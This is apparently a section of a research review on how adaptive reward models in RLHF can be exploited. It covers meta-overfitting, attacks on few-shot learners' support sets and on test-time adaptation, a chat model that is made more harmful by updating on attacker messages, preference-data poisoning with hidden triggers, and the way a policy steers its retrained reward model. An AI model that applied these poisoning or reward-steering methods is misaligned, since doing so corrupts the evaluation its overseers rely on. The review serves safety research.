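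Recent work on learner overfitting mostly studies transformers, the networks behind language models, which can adapt to examples in their input without changing their parameters. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) gave transformers up to 50 examples of a weighted sum of ten inputs and had them predict the next result. Each task was a different set of ten weights, which is a direction in ten-dimensional space. They trained each model on directions within a certain angle of a fixed direction and tested it on all directions.

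Models trained on angles up to about 120° adapted well to new tasks inside that range and badly to tasks outside it. Models trained on a wider range adapted about equally well to every direction, including those they had never trained on. Noisy labels moved the threshold to about 135°, but changing the number of layers did not move it. Adapting to every direction required broad training, since a range of 120° already includes about 94% of all directions in ten dimensions.

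Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks from 4 to 2,048. Models trained on too few tasks failed even on new tasks inside the training range. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) likewise found, in several settings, that models trained on more diverse tasks generalised instead of memorising.

Narrow training also helped the specialised models make better predictions within their range than least squares, the standard general-purpose method, when only a few examples were available. They needed fewer examples because they had in effect already ruled out most possible tasks. This is a problem for fast-adapting reward models, because the assumptions that let them adapt quickly to familiar tasks fail on unfamiliar ones.

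Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, prove a related limit for a simplified transformer, which can adapt to any weighted combination of its training tasks, including combinations absent from training, but not to other tasks. A full transformer can fail even on tasks that meet this condition. Even the directions in the narrowest range that Goddard and colleagues used can be combined to produce every other direction, but models trained on that range failed outside it.

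### Evidence from personalised models

Memorisation also occurs in reward models. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) studied variational preference learning (VPL), in which one network compresses a user's past comparisons (the support set) into a short code and a second network uses that code to score answers. They simulated users who cared about different qualities, such as honesty or helpfulness, and compared VPL with an ordinary reward model, which scores each answer the same for every user. Both models were built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, and the table shows how often each predicted users' choices correctly.

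| Reward model | Choices between pets | Two kinds of user | Four kinds of user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.5% | 62.3% | 57.1% |
| VPL | 99.7% | 62.4% | 57.0% |
| VPL with Kim and Kim's remedy | 100% | 63.3% | 61.6% |

When Kim and Kim tested VPL with four kinds of user, the code was the same for everyone at every penalty setting they tried, so VPL had become an ordinary reward model. A larger Llama had the same problem even on the simple pet data. When they reversed every choice a user had made, the code barely changed. They suggest that real text is hard to compress into a code, and that the scoring network can predict most choices from the answers alone.

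Their remedy resembles making tasks mutually exclusive. For each user they invent an opposite who makes the reverse choice every time, and they train the first network to give the two users opposite codes. But a code that varies between users may still be of little use. With two kinds of user, 88% of the numbers in VPL's code varied, yet its accuracy was almost the same as the ordinary model's.

*VISTA* (2026), a method for inferring users' values from survey answers, uses the same remedy and calls the collapse a known limitation. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests for the collapse by reversing labels in a personalised reward model's examples and counting how often the prediction changes. The test uses cases where reversing the labels should also reverse the right answer.

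Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in a language model that predicts users' ratings and category choices (*Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*). They optimised a shared instruction for turning a user's history into a profile. Giving each user someone else's history changed validation accuracy for categories by only 3.3 percentage points (95% interval −5.0 to 11.7). That interval is too wide to rule out a moderate effect, but accuracy was also about 9 points lower on new users than on the 30 used to select the instruction.

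Evidence of learner overfitting in reward models is weaker. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, show that a standard transformer reward model remains biased when it adapts to unfamiliar kinds of preference. The model could adapt when it was also given how long people took to choose as input, so the bias may come from missing information rather than too narrow a set of training tasks.

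### What each form implies for exploitation

None of these experiments trained a policy against an overfitted reward model, so what follows is inference. Suppose each task is one version of a policy, and the support set is a batch of new human comparisons of its answers. If the raters' standards stay the same, their actual preferences are a single function that fits every task. The tasks are then not mutually exclusive, and the reward model can memorise. It could do this without learning the raters' preferences, by recognising each training policy's style and recalling which of that policy's answers raters disliked.

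When a reward model has completely memorised its training tasks, the examples and labels in the support set can't change its scores. A policy therefore can't steer the model through the support set, but new labels can't correct the model either. If a later policy learned to pad its answers with apologies, raters could mark down every such answer and the scores would stay the same. The reward model would be as open to static exploitation as a frozen one, while its developers believed it was adapting.

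Partial memorisation gives less protection from steering than full memorisation. Yin and colleagues found that MAML still used the support set on some new tasks, but slowly and with large errors. The policy could steer even a model that had fully memorised its training tasks if developers later used the policy's outputs to retrain the shared starting parameters.

A reward model with learner overfitting responds to new labels but may make the wrong correction. For example, a model whose errors in training always concerned length might learn to adapt only by changing the weight it gives to length. If the policy then begins to flatter users and raters dislike this, the model can still only adjust for length. Suppose length and flattery are measured in standard deviations from the average, their correlation is 0.5, and the true score is minus the amount of flattery. The best available correction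 is then a weight of −0.5 on length, which removes only a quarter of the squared error, however many labels arrive. With this correction, an answer that is one standard deviation shorter than average and one standard deviation more flattering scores +0.5, although its true score is −1.

Policy training would tend to find answers that the reward model overrates and can't learn to score correctly. Adaptation removes the errors that the reward model can correct, so the answers that remain overrated are increasingly of this kind.

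Meta-overfitting therefore doesn't by itself show that adaptation makes steering easier. Memorisation makes steering harder, and the mistaken correction in the length example would occur even if the policy had no influence over which answers raters saw. But some remedies for memorisation could make steering easier. Training on reversed labels teaches a model to follow whatever labels are in its support set. This is useful when two users want opposite things, but a reward model trained this way on correctness could learn to prefer wrong answers whenever the new labels ranked them higher.

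## Attacks on the examples a fast learner adapts to

Most evidence about how much someone can control a learner by supplying its support set comes from image classifiers, which security researchers attack with changes too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, 2022) distinguishes two such attacks. A query attack alters a new image after the learner has adapted, to make the learner misclassify it. A support attack alters the images that the learner adapts to, which can change its answers on every later image.

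A query attack leaves the learner unchanged, so it is a form of static exploitation. A support attack resembles steering, because an adaptive reward model learns from the policy's outputs much as a classifier learns from its support set.

### Altering a few of 25 images

Xu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, attacked the support set of a MAML classifier. Each task used five classes of photograph from Mini-ImageNet with five labelled examples of each, so the learner adapted to 25 images. The attacker knew the model's parameters and its adaptation procedure, and looked for the altered images that solve

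$$\max_{\tilde S}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in S} L\big(f(x;\ \theta'(\tilde S)),\ y\big)$$

Here $S$ is the original support set, $\tilde S$ is the altered copy, $\theta'(\tilde S)$ is the learner's parameters after adapting to that copy, and $L$ is the loss on image $x$ with correct label $y$. The attacker can't see the test images, so it uses the original support images instead. It may alter only a fixed number of images, and may change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The altered images keep their correct labels, so a person checking the support set would find nothing wrong.

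The attack traces how each pixel affects each adaptation step, shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats this 100 times. It adds images one at a time, always choosing the one that does the most damage. The table gives average accuracy on new images, where guessing gives 20%. Xu and colleagues left out tasks on which the unattacked learner scored below about 55%.

| Support images altered | 1 adaptation step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
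|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 64.8% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 48.2% | 55.6% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 44.6% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 25.6% | 33.0% | 40.6% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 20.4% | 22.8% |
| 10, with random noise | 62.2% | 64.1% | 65.4% |

Altering one image out of 25 lowered the learner's score by 15 points after one step. Random noise of the same size on ten images lowered it by about one point, so the damage came from which changes were chosen, not their size. Altering ten images cancelled the whole benefit of meta-learning, since the learner then did worse than a network that started from random parameters and adapted to clean images, which scored between 23% and 28%.

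An attacker who altered only pictures of one class, such as dogs, could also make the learner worse at recognising a different class, such as cats. This effect was clearest after a single adaptation step. It hardly appeared in Prototypical Networks. This method averages the examples of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average, so a changed picture of a dog moves only the average for dogs.

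Xu and colleagues conclude that meta-learning makes a model more vulnerable to poisoning, because the model adapts to few examples in few steps. But they did not attack a conventional learner trained on the same 25 images. Any method that learns from 25 examples may be easy to poison, so their experiment can't separate the effect of meta-learning from that of having so little data.

### Why more adaptation steps helped

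Attacks harmed the ten-step learner less than the one-step learner, even though ten steps on the same images would normally move a model's parameters further than one. The opposite result would be expected if adaptation itself were the weakness. With one altered image, the ten-step learner lost 9.9 points and the one-step learner lost 15.1. With five, they lost 25.9 and 37.7 points. The advantage nearly disappeared with ten altered images, when they lost 43.7 and 47.1. On the handwritten characters of Omniglot, taking five steps was a little safer than taking one, but taking ten was no safer than taking five.

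The paper reports this pattern without explaining it. One possible reason is that the clean examples undo the first step's damage in later steps. Suppose a reward model starts with zero weight on correctness and on length, and adapts to four comparisons. In three of them, the rater chose an answer that was one unit more correct and equally long. In the fourth, the rater chose an answer that was four units longer and four units less correct. With a step size of 0.1, the fourth comparison dominates the first step because its differences are so large, and the correctness weight falls to −0.05. The model now fits that comparison fairly well, so it has less effect on later steps, while the other three continue to raise the correctness weight. By the third step the weight is positive, and after ten it is 0.48.

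Meanwhile, the length weight rises from 0.20 after one step to 0.90 after ten, because none of the other comparisons involves length. Extra steps help only where clean examples can contradict a bad one, and otherwise make things worse. A policy's newest answers probably have some features that the older comparisons lack, and more steps would not protect the reward model on those features.

The ten-step learner may also have been harder to attack because the attacker had to trace each pixel's influence through ten updates instead of one, with the same 100 rounds of optimisation. A more thorough attack might narrow the gap.

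### Whether images that fool a learner also poison it

Policy training tends to find answers that the current reward model overrates, so it matters whether examples that fool a learner are also harmful when the learner adapts to them.

Oldewage and colleagues tested this on Simple CNAPs, a method in which a second network computes some of the classifier's parameters from the support set. Their main attack optimised a group of support images together, through the adaptation procedure. They compared it with what they call a swap attack, in which they built images that fooled the already adapted classifier and then moved them into the support set. When the attacker had full access to the target and altered 20% of the examples, the jointly optimised images did far more damage than the swapped ones.

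The jointly optimised images lost that advantage against a classifier with a slightly different image-processing network, where they did no better than the swapped ones. The researchers tried to make them transfer better but failed. When half of the support set was altered, both the transfer and the advantage over swapping were much weaker. An attacker who doesn't know exactly how the learner will adapt may gain little from planning for that adaptation.

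Swapping in adversarial images can have only a small effect, though. In *Adversarial Meta-Learning*, Yin, Tang and colleagues (2018) gave MAML support sets in which 40% of the images were ordinary adversarial images, made in a single step to fool the classifier. Accuracy on clean test images fell from 61.5% to 56.7%. Even when every support image was adversarial, the learner still scored 41.5%. Xu and colleagues altered 40% of a support set of the same size, also with ten adaptation steps, and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 22.8%. The comparison is rough because the two attacks allowed changes of different sizes, but the gap between a 5-point drop and a 44-point drop suggests that optimising for the learner's update matters a great deal when the target is known.

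### Protecting the item being judged

Meta-learned classifiers are vulnerable to query attacks, which alter the images to be classified. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019) tested three methods that had scored between 70% and 78% on Mini-ImageNet. When they used 20 rounds of optimisation to alter each test image, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, all three methods scored 0%.

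Their remedy, adversarial querying, changes the outer loop of meta-learning. The learner adapts to a clean support set as usual, but the training procedure then attacks the query images before measuring the loss. This favours starting parameters that still resist attack after adaptation. The table gives their results with five examples per class. R2-D2 adapts only the last layer of the network, and ADML is the defence that Yin, Tang and colleagues had proposed.

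| Learner | Clean test images | Attacked test images |
|---|---|---|
| R2-D2, ordinary training | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| R2-D2, adversarial querying | 57.9% | 31.5% |
| MAML, ordinary training | 60.3% | 0.03% |
| MAML, adversarial querying | 33.5% | 23.1% |
| MAML, attacks on support images too | 30.0% | 22.6% |
| MAML, adversarial querying, last layer only | 40.1% | 25.2% |
| ADML | 47.8% | 18.5% |

Also attacking the support images during training brought no benefit. Letting MAML adapt only its last layer improved both scores, which suggests that much of the robustness depends on features that full adaptation would disturb. Some reward models already restrict adaptation in this way. For instance, the personalised model from Cai and colleagues changes only the weights on a few shared base functions.

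ADML uses adversarial images in both loops. In each task, one copy of the model adapts to adversarial images and the outer loop tests it on clean ones, while another copy adapts to clean images and is tested on adversarial ones. In the original experiments, this nearly removed the effect of adversarial support images, with accuracy falling only from 59.4% to 58.1% when all 25 were altered. ADML also scored 57.0% on adversarial test images, but those came from a one-step attack. Against the 20-step attack from Goldblum and colleagues, a reimplementation of ADML scored 18.5%. They did not retest it with adversarial support images, so the evidence that it resists those comes only from the weaker attack.

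Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, added a penalty for errors on attacked images either to both loops or to the outer loop alone, and found the two versions about equally robust. With one example per class, ordinary MAML scored 43.6% on clean images and 3.2% on attacked ones. Adding the penalty to the outer loop alone gave 40.9% and 22.9%. Adding attacks to the adaptation stage at test time barely changed these scores (39.6% and 23.5%). Developers could therefore train for robustness once, in advance, and keep adaptation fast and simple.

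With five classes, a classifier that ignored the image would score 20% however strong the attack, so 23% is only slightly better. The results on CIFAR-FS, an easier set of small photographs, are more convincing. There, R2-D2 with adversarial querying reached 44.8% under attack with five examples per class. In all of these tests the attacker altered only the image being judged. They show that outer-loop training can reduce static exploitation of a learner that has adapted to clean examples, but they don't test what happens when an attacker has tampered with the support set.

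### Classifiers that update while in use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a deployed model to the inputs it receives, usually without labels. This closely resembles how some reward models adapt to a policy's unlabelled answers.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, attacked six such methods. Many image networks rescale their internal signals using a mean and a variance, and these methods calculate both from the current batch of images instead of the training data. One user's images therefore affect how the network processes everyone else's in the same batch. By adding 10 malicious images to a batch of 200, an attacker could make the network give a chosen wrong label to someone else's unaltered image. The attack succeeded in at least 92.8% of trials on ImageNet-C, a set of distorted photographs.

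The attacker in these trials knew the model's current parameters and could see the other users' images. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that both assumptions exaggerate the danger. Their attacker knows only the model's starting parameters, sees only its own images and the model's answers to them, and has to share the stream of inputs with honest users. They measured the error on honest users' images from CIFAR-10-C, a set of small distorted pictures, and averaged it over seven adaptation methods.

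| Condition | Average error | TENT | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18.3% | 19.7% | 16.5% |
| The 2023 attack, under the new limits | 20.1% | 26.0% | 17.7% |
| Strongest new attack, by average error | 36.3% | 73.9% | 17.5% |

Under these limits, the 2023 attack added less than two percentage points to the average error. In its original setting, where malicious images made up 20% of each batch, it had raised error on milder distortions from about 11% to 28%. The new attacks, designed for the restricted setting, were much stronger. But even under the strongest attack, adapting models were on average more accurate than a model that never adapted, which had an error of 43.8% on the same images. TENT, which trains the network to be more confident in its own guesses, was a clear exception.

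CoTTA hardly changed under any attack. It learns from a very slow-moving average of its past parameters, which may contribute to its resistance, but a model can resist these attacks quite well without that average. Su and colleagues tested CoTTA's components by adding them one after another to a simple method like TENT. Under the strongest attack, error fell from 73.9% to 35.9% when the model skipped images it classified with low confidence, to 20.1% when it also had to give consistent answers to distorted copies of each image, and to 19.8% when the slow average was added. Under the second attack, the slow average lowered error from 24.0% to 20.2%. Su and colleagues added the average last and did not test it alone, so the experiment can't show how much it would achieve without the other two components.

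Wu and colleagues tried a defence closer to an anchor, a part of the evaluation that new inputs can't change. They calculated the network's mean and variance by giving 60% of the weight to the original training data and 40% to the current batch. Combined with a network trained to resist adversarial images, this reduced the attack's success rate to about 20% when 20 of the 200 images were malicious, with little loss of accuracy on non-malicious inputs. More malicious images could still defeat the defence.

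### A language model that learns from its users

Language models offer a more direct test, because an attacker can influence them through ordinary text. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, studied a simulated chat service that updates a small set of parameters on each message a user sends and keeps the changes until the conversation ends. The attacker could only send messages and read replies. The researchers ran 100 prepared conversations, each leading to a harmful request, on four openly available models, sending the same messages with updating on and off.

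With updating on, the models complied with the final request more often, by an average of 13 percentage points for a single reply and 22 points for at least one success in ten attempts. Llama 3.1 8B went from 20% to 51% on the second measure. The messages were the same with updating on or off, so the difference comes from updating, including any effect it had on the models' earlier replies.

The researchers also left updating switched on but changed what the model learned from. The model answered the attacker's messages as before, then updated on unrelated text or on harmless text about the same topic. This removed most of the increase, so the danger came mainly from adapting to text the attacker had chosen. A filter on incoming messages flagged every attack before the final request, but a detector for unsafe updates missed every successful attack on the one model tested.

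This is the clearest evidence here that adaptation can create a weakness that a frozen model lacks, and the attacker needed no access to the model's internals. But it compares updating with not updating, rather than faster updates with slower ones. The model also learned to predict the user's text and received no judgments of quality, whereas most adaptive reward models keep some human comparisons that could counteract a bad update. Feng and colleagues describe a related attack by Khattar and colleagues on test-time reinforcement learning, where a model earns reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, so the evaluator depends entirely on the policy. Harmful prompts in the unlabelled data amplified harmful behaviour there too.

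### Poisoned preference data

The labels stayed correct in the image experiments, but an attacker who can submit comparisons of answers may also falsify the labels. Such attacks succeed against ordinary reward models. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoned comparisons teach a reward model to prefer answers that comply with harmful requests, but only when the prompt contains a trigger. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, an attack in which a dishonest annotator flips preference labels so that the finished chatbot writes unusually long answers after a trigger word.

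Estimates of how much poisoned data an attacker needs vary widely. *SAFER* (2025) cites an experiment in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a hidden trigger. That experiment used direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, which found that misleading the learner may require adding many comparisons. The results may differ because a trigger changes behaviour on only a few prompts, while misleading a policy in general means outweighing the clean data on almost all of them.

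These attacks target datasets collected in advance, so they don't show whether a fast-adapting reward model is easier to poison. How much old data the model keeps seems to matter at least as much as how fast it adapts. Suppose an attacker controls 50 comparisons in a new batch of 1,000. Those 50 make up 5% of the data for a reward model that trains only on the newest batch, but about 0.05% for one that also keeps 100,000 older comparisons. However, the model that keeps old data would train on the 50 false comparisons in every later update, while one that discards each batch would stop training on them.

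The attacker also needs a way to tamper with the preference data. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which poisons the preference data used to train image generators, assumes that the attacker has access to the people who label the data, and states that it can't verify this assumption. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* points out that there are no preference labels to falsify when a fixed rule checks each answer, as in many mathematics and programming tasks. The policy can still exploit mistakes in the rule.

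### How closely a policy resembles these attackers

A policy in training lacks several of the attackers' advantages. Xu and colleagues' attacker could calculate how each pixel would change the learner's next update. A policy receives only the current reward model's scores for its answers, so an ordinary training step doesn't directly reward it for making a later reward model give higher scores. It also doesn't normally write the labels, although it may influence the people who do.

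In other respects, a policy is better placed than the image attackers. They usually controlled a minority of the examples, and their success rose steeply with their share, while a policy writes every new answer that the reward model adapts to. A policy also doesn't have to keep its changes invisible. It receives constant feedback, which Xu and colleagues' attacker did not, as *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* (2020) notes.

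Feedback can partly replace access to a model's internals. In Su and colleagues' experiments, the attacker trained a copy of the target model on the target's answers and used it to design images. Averaged over three adaptation methods, the two new attacks produced error rates of 42.0% and 42.7% with the copy, compared with 45.5% and 42.5% with the live model. But the attacker had the target's starting parameters. It also deliberately imitated the target, whereas a policy's training doesn't include building a copy of the reward model, even if many rounds of reward gradually make the policy's outputs reflect what the reward model scores highly.

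A policy's lack of intent matters most for which examples the reward model receives. Random noise barely affected Xu and colleagues' learner, and unrelated text did little to the chat models, so a large quantity of new data isn't enough to cause harm. A policy's answers aren't random, because training selects them for high scores, but it doesn't select them for their effect on the reward model's next update. If raters honestly label an answer that the reward model overrated, adapting to it may even correct the model, as happened in the Atari games that Ibarz and colleagues studied. None of these experiments tested the effect of selection directly, by adapting the same reward model to equally large sets of random answers, high-scoring answers and answers optimised to corrupt it, all with honest labels.

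## How a policy's outputs shift the next reward model

A policy can change what the next reward model learns, even if it cannot influence the raters and their labels are always correct, because it writes the answers they label. If it writes only long answers, the labels provide no direct evidence about short ones. The effect on training depends partly on whether the policy adapts to the reward model or the reward model adapts to the policy.

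### Which side adapts to the other

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic et al., 2021) studies people who change their behaviour to get a better result from a classifier, such as loan applicants who open extra credit cards to raise their credit scores. It models this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and can take into account how the follower will respond. The paper shows that which side leads depends on how often each side updates, and that the side that updates much faster becomes the follower. Earlier work assumed that the classifier's developer always leads.

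In their example, spammers rewrite their emails to get past a filter. If the filter stays the same for months, the spammers do best with emails that get past the current version, so the filter leads and the spammers follow. If the developer instead retrains the filter every couple of hours while the spammers rewrite their emails once a week, almost all of the week's clicks depend on filters already trained on the new emails. The spammers then do best with emails that still get through after retraining, which makes them the leader. Likewise, a policy leads when its evaluator adapts faster than it does.

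Leaders can exploit a system that adapts quickly. Zrnic and colleagues cite a report that ride-hailing drivers sometimes logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then logged back on.

But both sides can also benefit when the developer follows. Zrnic and colleagues study logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability that a case is positive. In their model, people whose true label is negative can change their features by a limited amount to look positive. The paper proves that neither side does worse when these people lead, whatever the original data. In simulations with a limit of 2 units, both sides did better when these people led and 10% or 50% of the cases were positive. Who led made no difference in the long run when 90% were positive or the limit was 1 unit.

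Their linear regression example can be worked by hand. Suppose a model predicts an outcome by multiplying one feature by a weight. The feature has mean 0 and variance 1, the correct weight is 1, and everyone can inflate their feature by up to 2 units. The model has no constant term, so it can't subtract the inflation. A developer who moves first has to expect the full 2 units, so the best weight is 0.2. Inflating the feature then raises each person's predicted outcome by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

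If the people move first and inflate the feature by $m$, the developer's best response is a weight of $1/(1+m^2)$. Each person gains $m/(1+m^2)$, which is greatest at $m = 1$. Inflating the feature further would lower its weight enough to reduce their gain. Their gain rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and the model's avoidable loss falls from 0.40 to 0.25.

This benefit requires foresight. People who consider only the current weight always inflate by the full 2 units, because any positive weight rewards inflating. The weight then returns to 0.2 however quickly the developer responds. Standard policy training also lacks this foresight, because it uses only the current reward model's scores.

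Researchers disagree about whether the reward model's designer or the policy leads in reinforcement learning from human feedback. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats the designer as the leader and describes reward hacking as a follower exploiting a badly specified commitment. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) uses the same order, which fits a long training run against a frozen reward model. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) make the policy the leader because they consider a reward model that retrains almost to convergence between policy updates. Both can be right, since developers affect the order by choosing how often to retrain the reward model.

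The results from Zrnic and colleagues apply only loosely to language models. Their proofs assume that the difference in speed is very large and that the people being classified learn to anticipate the developer's response. Their comparison of the two orders covers only linear and logistic regression.

### How one labelled answer changes other scores

A foresighted policy would need to know how each answer changes the reward model. The simplest case is a single update on a single answer. Suppose a rater gives answer $y$ its true score $u(y)$, the reward model gives it $r(y)$, and the loss is half the squared difference. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the score of that answer by

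$$\Delta r(y) \approx -\eta\,\big(r(y)-u(y)\big)\,\|\nabla r(y)\|^2$$

The difference $r(y)-u(y)$ is the error, which is positive if the reward model overrates the answer. The gradient $\nabla r(y)$ measures how much the score changes with each of the reward model's parameters, and its squared norm is the sum of the squares of those rates of change. The norm is squared because an answer with a large gradient both moves the parameters further and has a score that changes more for a given movement.

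Suppose the score is 5, the label is 2 and the squared norm is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update lowers the score by 0.3 to 4.7. With a learning rate of 0.5, it lowers the score by 1.5 to 3.5. If the policy keeps writing the same answer, the slower reward model takes 33 updates to bring the error below 0.1, and the faster one takes five. The faster reward model therefore removes this static exploit sooner if the labels are accurate.

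However, too high a learning rate can make the reward model overcorrect. If the squared norm were 4, a learning rate of 0.5 would lower the score by 6, from 5 to −1. The reward model would then underrate the answer by as much as it had overrated it.

The same update also changes the scores of answers that nobody labelled. For another answer $z$, the change is

$$\Delta r(z) \approx -\eta\,\big(r(y)-u(y)\big)\,\nabla r(z)\cdot\nabla r(y)$$

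The dot product measures how much the two scores depend on the same parameters in the same direction. Suppose the reward model is a weighted sum of features, and the labelled answer is one unit longer than the average answer but otherwise the same. Its score of 5 comes entirely from a weight of 5 on length, which the update lowers to 4.7 or 3.5. The update also changes other answers' scores according to their length.

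| Answer | Length relative to average | Change at rate 0.1 | Change at rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labelled answer | +1 | −0.30 | −1.50 |
| Another long answer | +0.8 | −0.24 | −1.20 |
| An answer of average length | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A short answer | −0.4 | +0.12 | +0.60 |

If the other long answer was excellent and already had the right score, the faster reward model now underrates it by 1.2. The short answer gains 0.6 regardless of its quality. The label was correct, but the reward model could apply it only by changing how it scored length in general. The policy's bad long answer therefore caused the next reward model to score short answers higher.

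A higher learning rate increases both the correction to the labeled answer's score and the side effects on other answers' scores. Whether the side effects do harm depends on how well the reward model's features separate good answers from bad ones. If an honest label on one bad answer also lowers the scores of other bad answers, a faster update fixes many errors at once.

### The steering term

Developers usually retrain on many answers, not one. Gauthier and colleagues derive what happens when the reward model fits the policy's current outputs as well as it can. Let $\omega$ be the policy's parameters and $\theta$ the reward model's. The policy tries to increase $J(\omega,\theta)$, its average score minus the usual penalty for KL distance. The reward model minimises its loss $L(\omega,\theta)$, which depends on $\omega$ because the policy writes the training examples. If $\theta^*(\omega)$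 is the result of retraining, the policy's objective after retraining is

$$F(\omega) = J\big(\omega,\theta^*(\omega)\big)$$

A change in the policy affects $F$ in two ways, and the chain rule separates them:

$$\frac{dF}{d\omega} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \omega} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\omega}$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second, the steering term, multiplies the policy's effect on the reward model's parameters by the effect of those parameters on the average score.

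The second of these effects follows from the fact that retraining stops where the gradient of the loss is zero. After a small change in the policy, the reward model has to move until the gradient is zero again. This gives

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\omega} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\omega}\nabla_\theta L$$

where $H$, the Hessian, describes how steeply the loss curves around its minimum. The policy's change pushes the reward model in some direction, and $H^{-1}$ converts that push into movement. Where the loss curves steeply, perhaps because many examples already constrain those parameters, the same push moves the reward model less.

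Gauthier and colleagues then show that the steering term is equivalent to adding a bonus or penalty to each answer's reward. With squared error, the effective reward is

$$\tilde r(y) = r(y) - \big(r(y)-u(y)\big)\;\bar g\cdot H^{-1}\nabla r(y)$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average of $\nabla r$ over the policy's outputs, so moving the reward model's parameters in that direction would raise the policy's average score fastest. The bonus is large when an answer's label pushes the reward model in that direction. A single update on one answer gives a special case of this formula, with the learning rate in place of $H^{-1}$ and the answer's own gradient in place of $\bar g$.

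A deliberately bad reward model illustrates the formula. Suppose the model has one parameter and gives every answer the same score. The policy writes good answers, labelled 8, and bad answers, labelled 2, equally often. Retraining sets the score to the average, 5, so ordinary policy training does not favor the good answers. But each good answer raises the average and each bad one lowers it. In this case $\bar g$, $H$ and $\nabla r$ all equal 1, so the effective reward is 5 + 3 = 8 for good answers and 5 − 3 = 2 for bad ones. These match the labels, so a policy that took its effect on the next reward model into account would have the right incentive.

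This result holds beyond the example. When a reward model has a freely adjustable constant and fits the policy's current answers by least squares, its average error on those answers is zero, because otherwise changing the constant would improve the fit. The policy's average score after retraining therefore equals its average true score. A foresighted policy that raises its average score after retraining also raises its average true score, even if the reward model is wrong about nearly every individual answer. This is the clearest reason foresight is corrective when the labels are true.

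The result is less exact in practice because comparisons determine only differences in score, so a constant has no effect on the fit and can't guarantee that the average is right. Gauthier and colleagues derive a similar effective reward for comparisons against a fixed reference policy, where the error is the difference between the predicted and true probabilities of winning.

Keeping old data also changes the policy's incentive. If half the examples in the one-parameter reward model were old answers that the policy couldn't change, each new answer would move the score half as far. This would halve both the policy's ability to steer the reward model and its incentive to write good answers. A policy that planned over several rounds could also exploit the old labels. Suppose it first wrote 100 answers honestly labelled 8, then 100 honestly labelled 2. A reward model that kept all the data would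 score the bad answers at 5, while one trained only on the newest batch would score them at 2.

If the policy could influence the labels as well, a process that researchers call riggable learning, foresight could instead lead it to corrupt them.

### Why a short-sighted policy can settle on bad answers

Gauthier and colleagues think that ignoring the steering term in training leads to what they call alignment collapse, in which the policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates and retraining on those answers fails to bring it back. They blame the policy's short-sightedness because a policy with foresight would lower the value of overrated answers in advance.

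Their paper gives two accounts of why retraining fails, and these don't fit together well. In the main account, feedback on the exploited answers reinforces the errors. But an honest label moves the labelled answer's score towards the truth, unless the update overshoots. Otherwise, reinforcement would have to come from effects on other answers, or from the reward model forgetting what it had learned. An appendix gives the more plausible account that the reward model corrects each error too late, after the policy has moved on to answers whose scores are still wrong.

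Their proof for a simplified linear reward model shows a third possibility, in which the reward model is perfectly accurate about the policy's current answers but still pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

Suppose one number, $s$, describes an answer, such as its level of detail. The answer's true quality peaks at 10 when $s$ is 3.46 and falls on either side, following $10\,e^{-0.3(s-3.46)^2}$. The reward model is linear, so its score is $ws$ for some weight $w$. The policy incurs a penalty of $0.1s^2$ for moving away from zero, which plays the role of the KL penalty. These values for the peak and the penalty come from one of the paper's simulations.

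A short-sighted policy chooses the $s$ that maximises $ws - 0.1s^2$, which is $5w$. As long as the true quality of that answer is above its score, retraining raises $w$ and the policy increases $s$. If the updates are small, the process stops where score and quality are equal, at an $s$ of about 4.99. Both are then about 5, which is half the best possible quality. The reward model now scores the policy's answer correctly, so honest labels on that answer don't correct the model any further. But at this point the score still rises with $s$, while the true quality falls steeply.

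A foresighted policy would account for retraining, which makes the score match the true quality of whatever the policy writes. It would therefore maximise true quality minus the cost, choosing an $s$ of about 3.35, where quality is 9.96.

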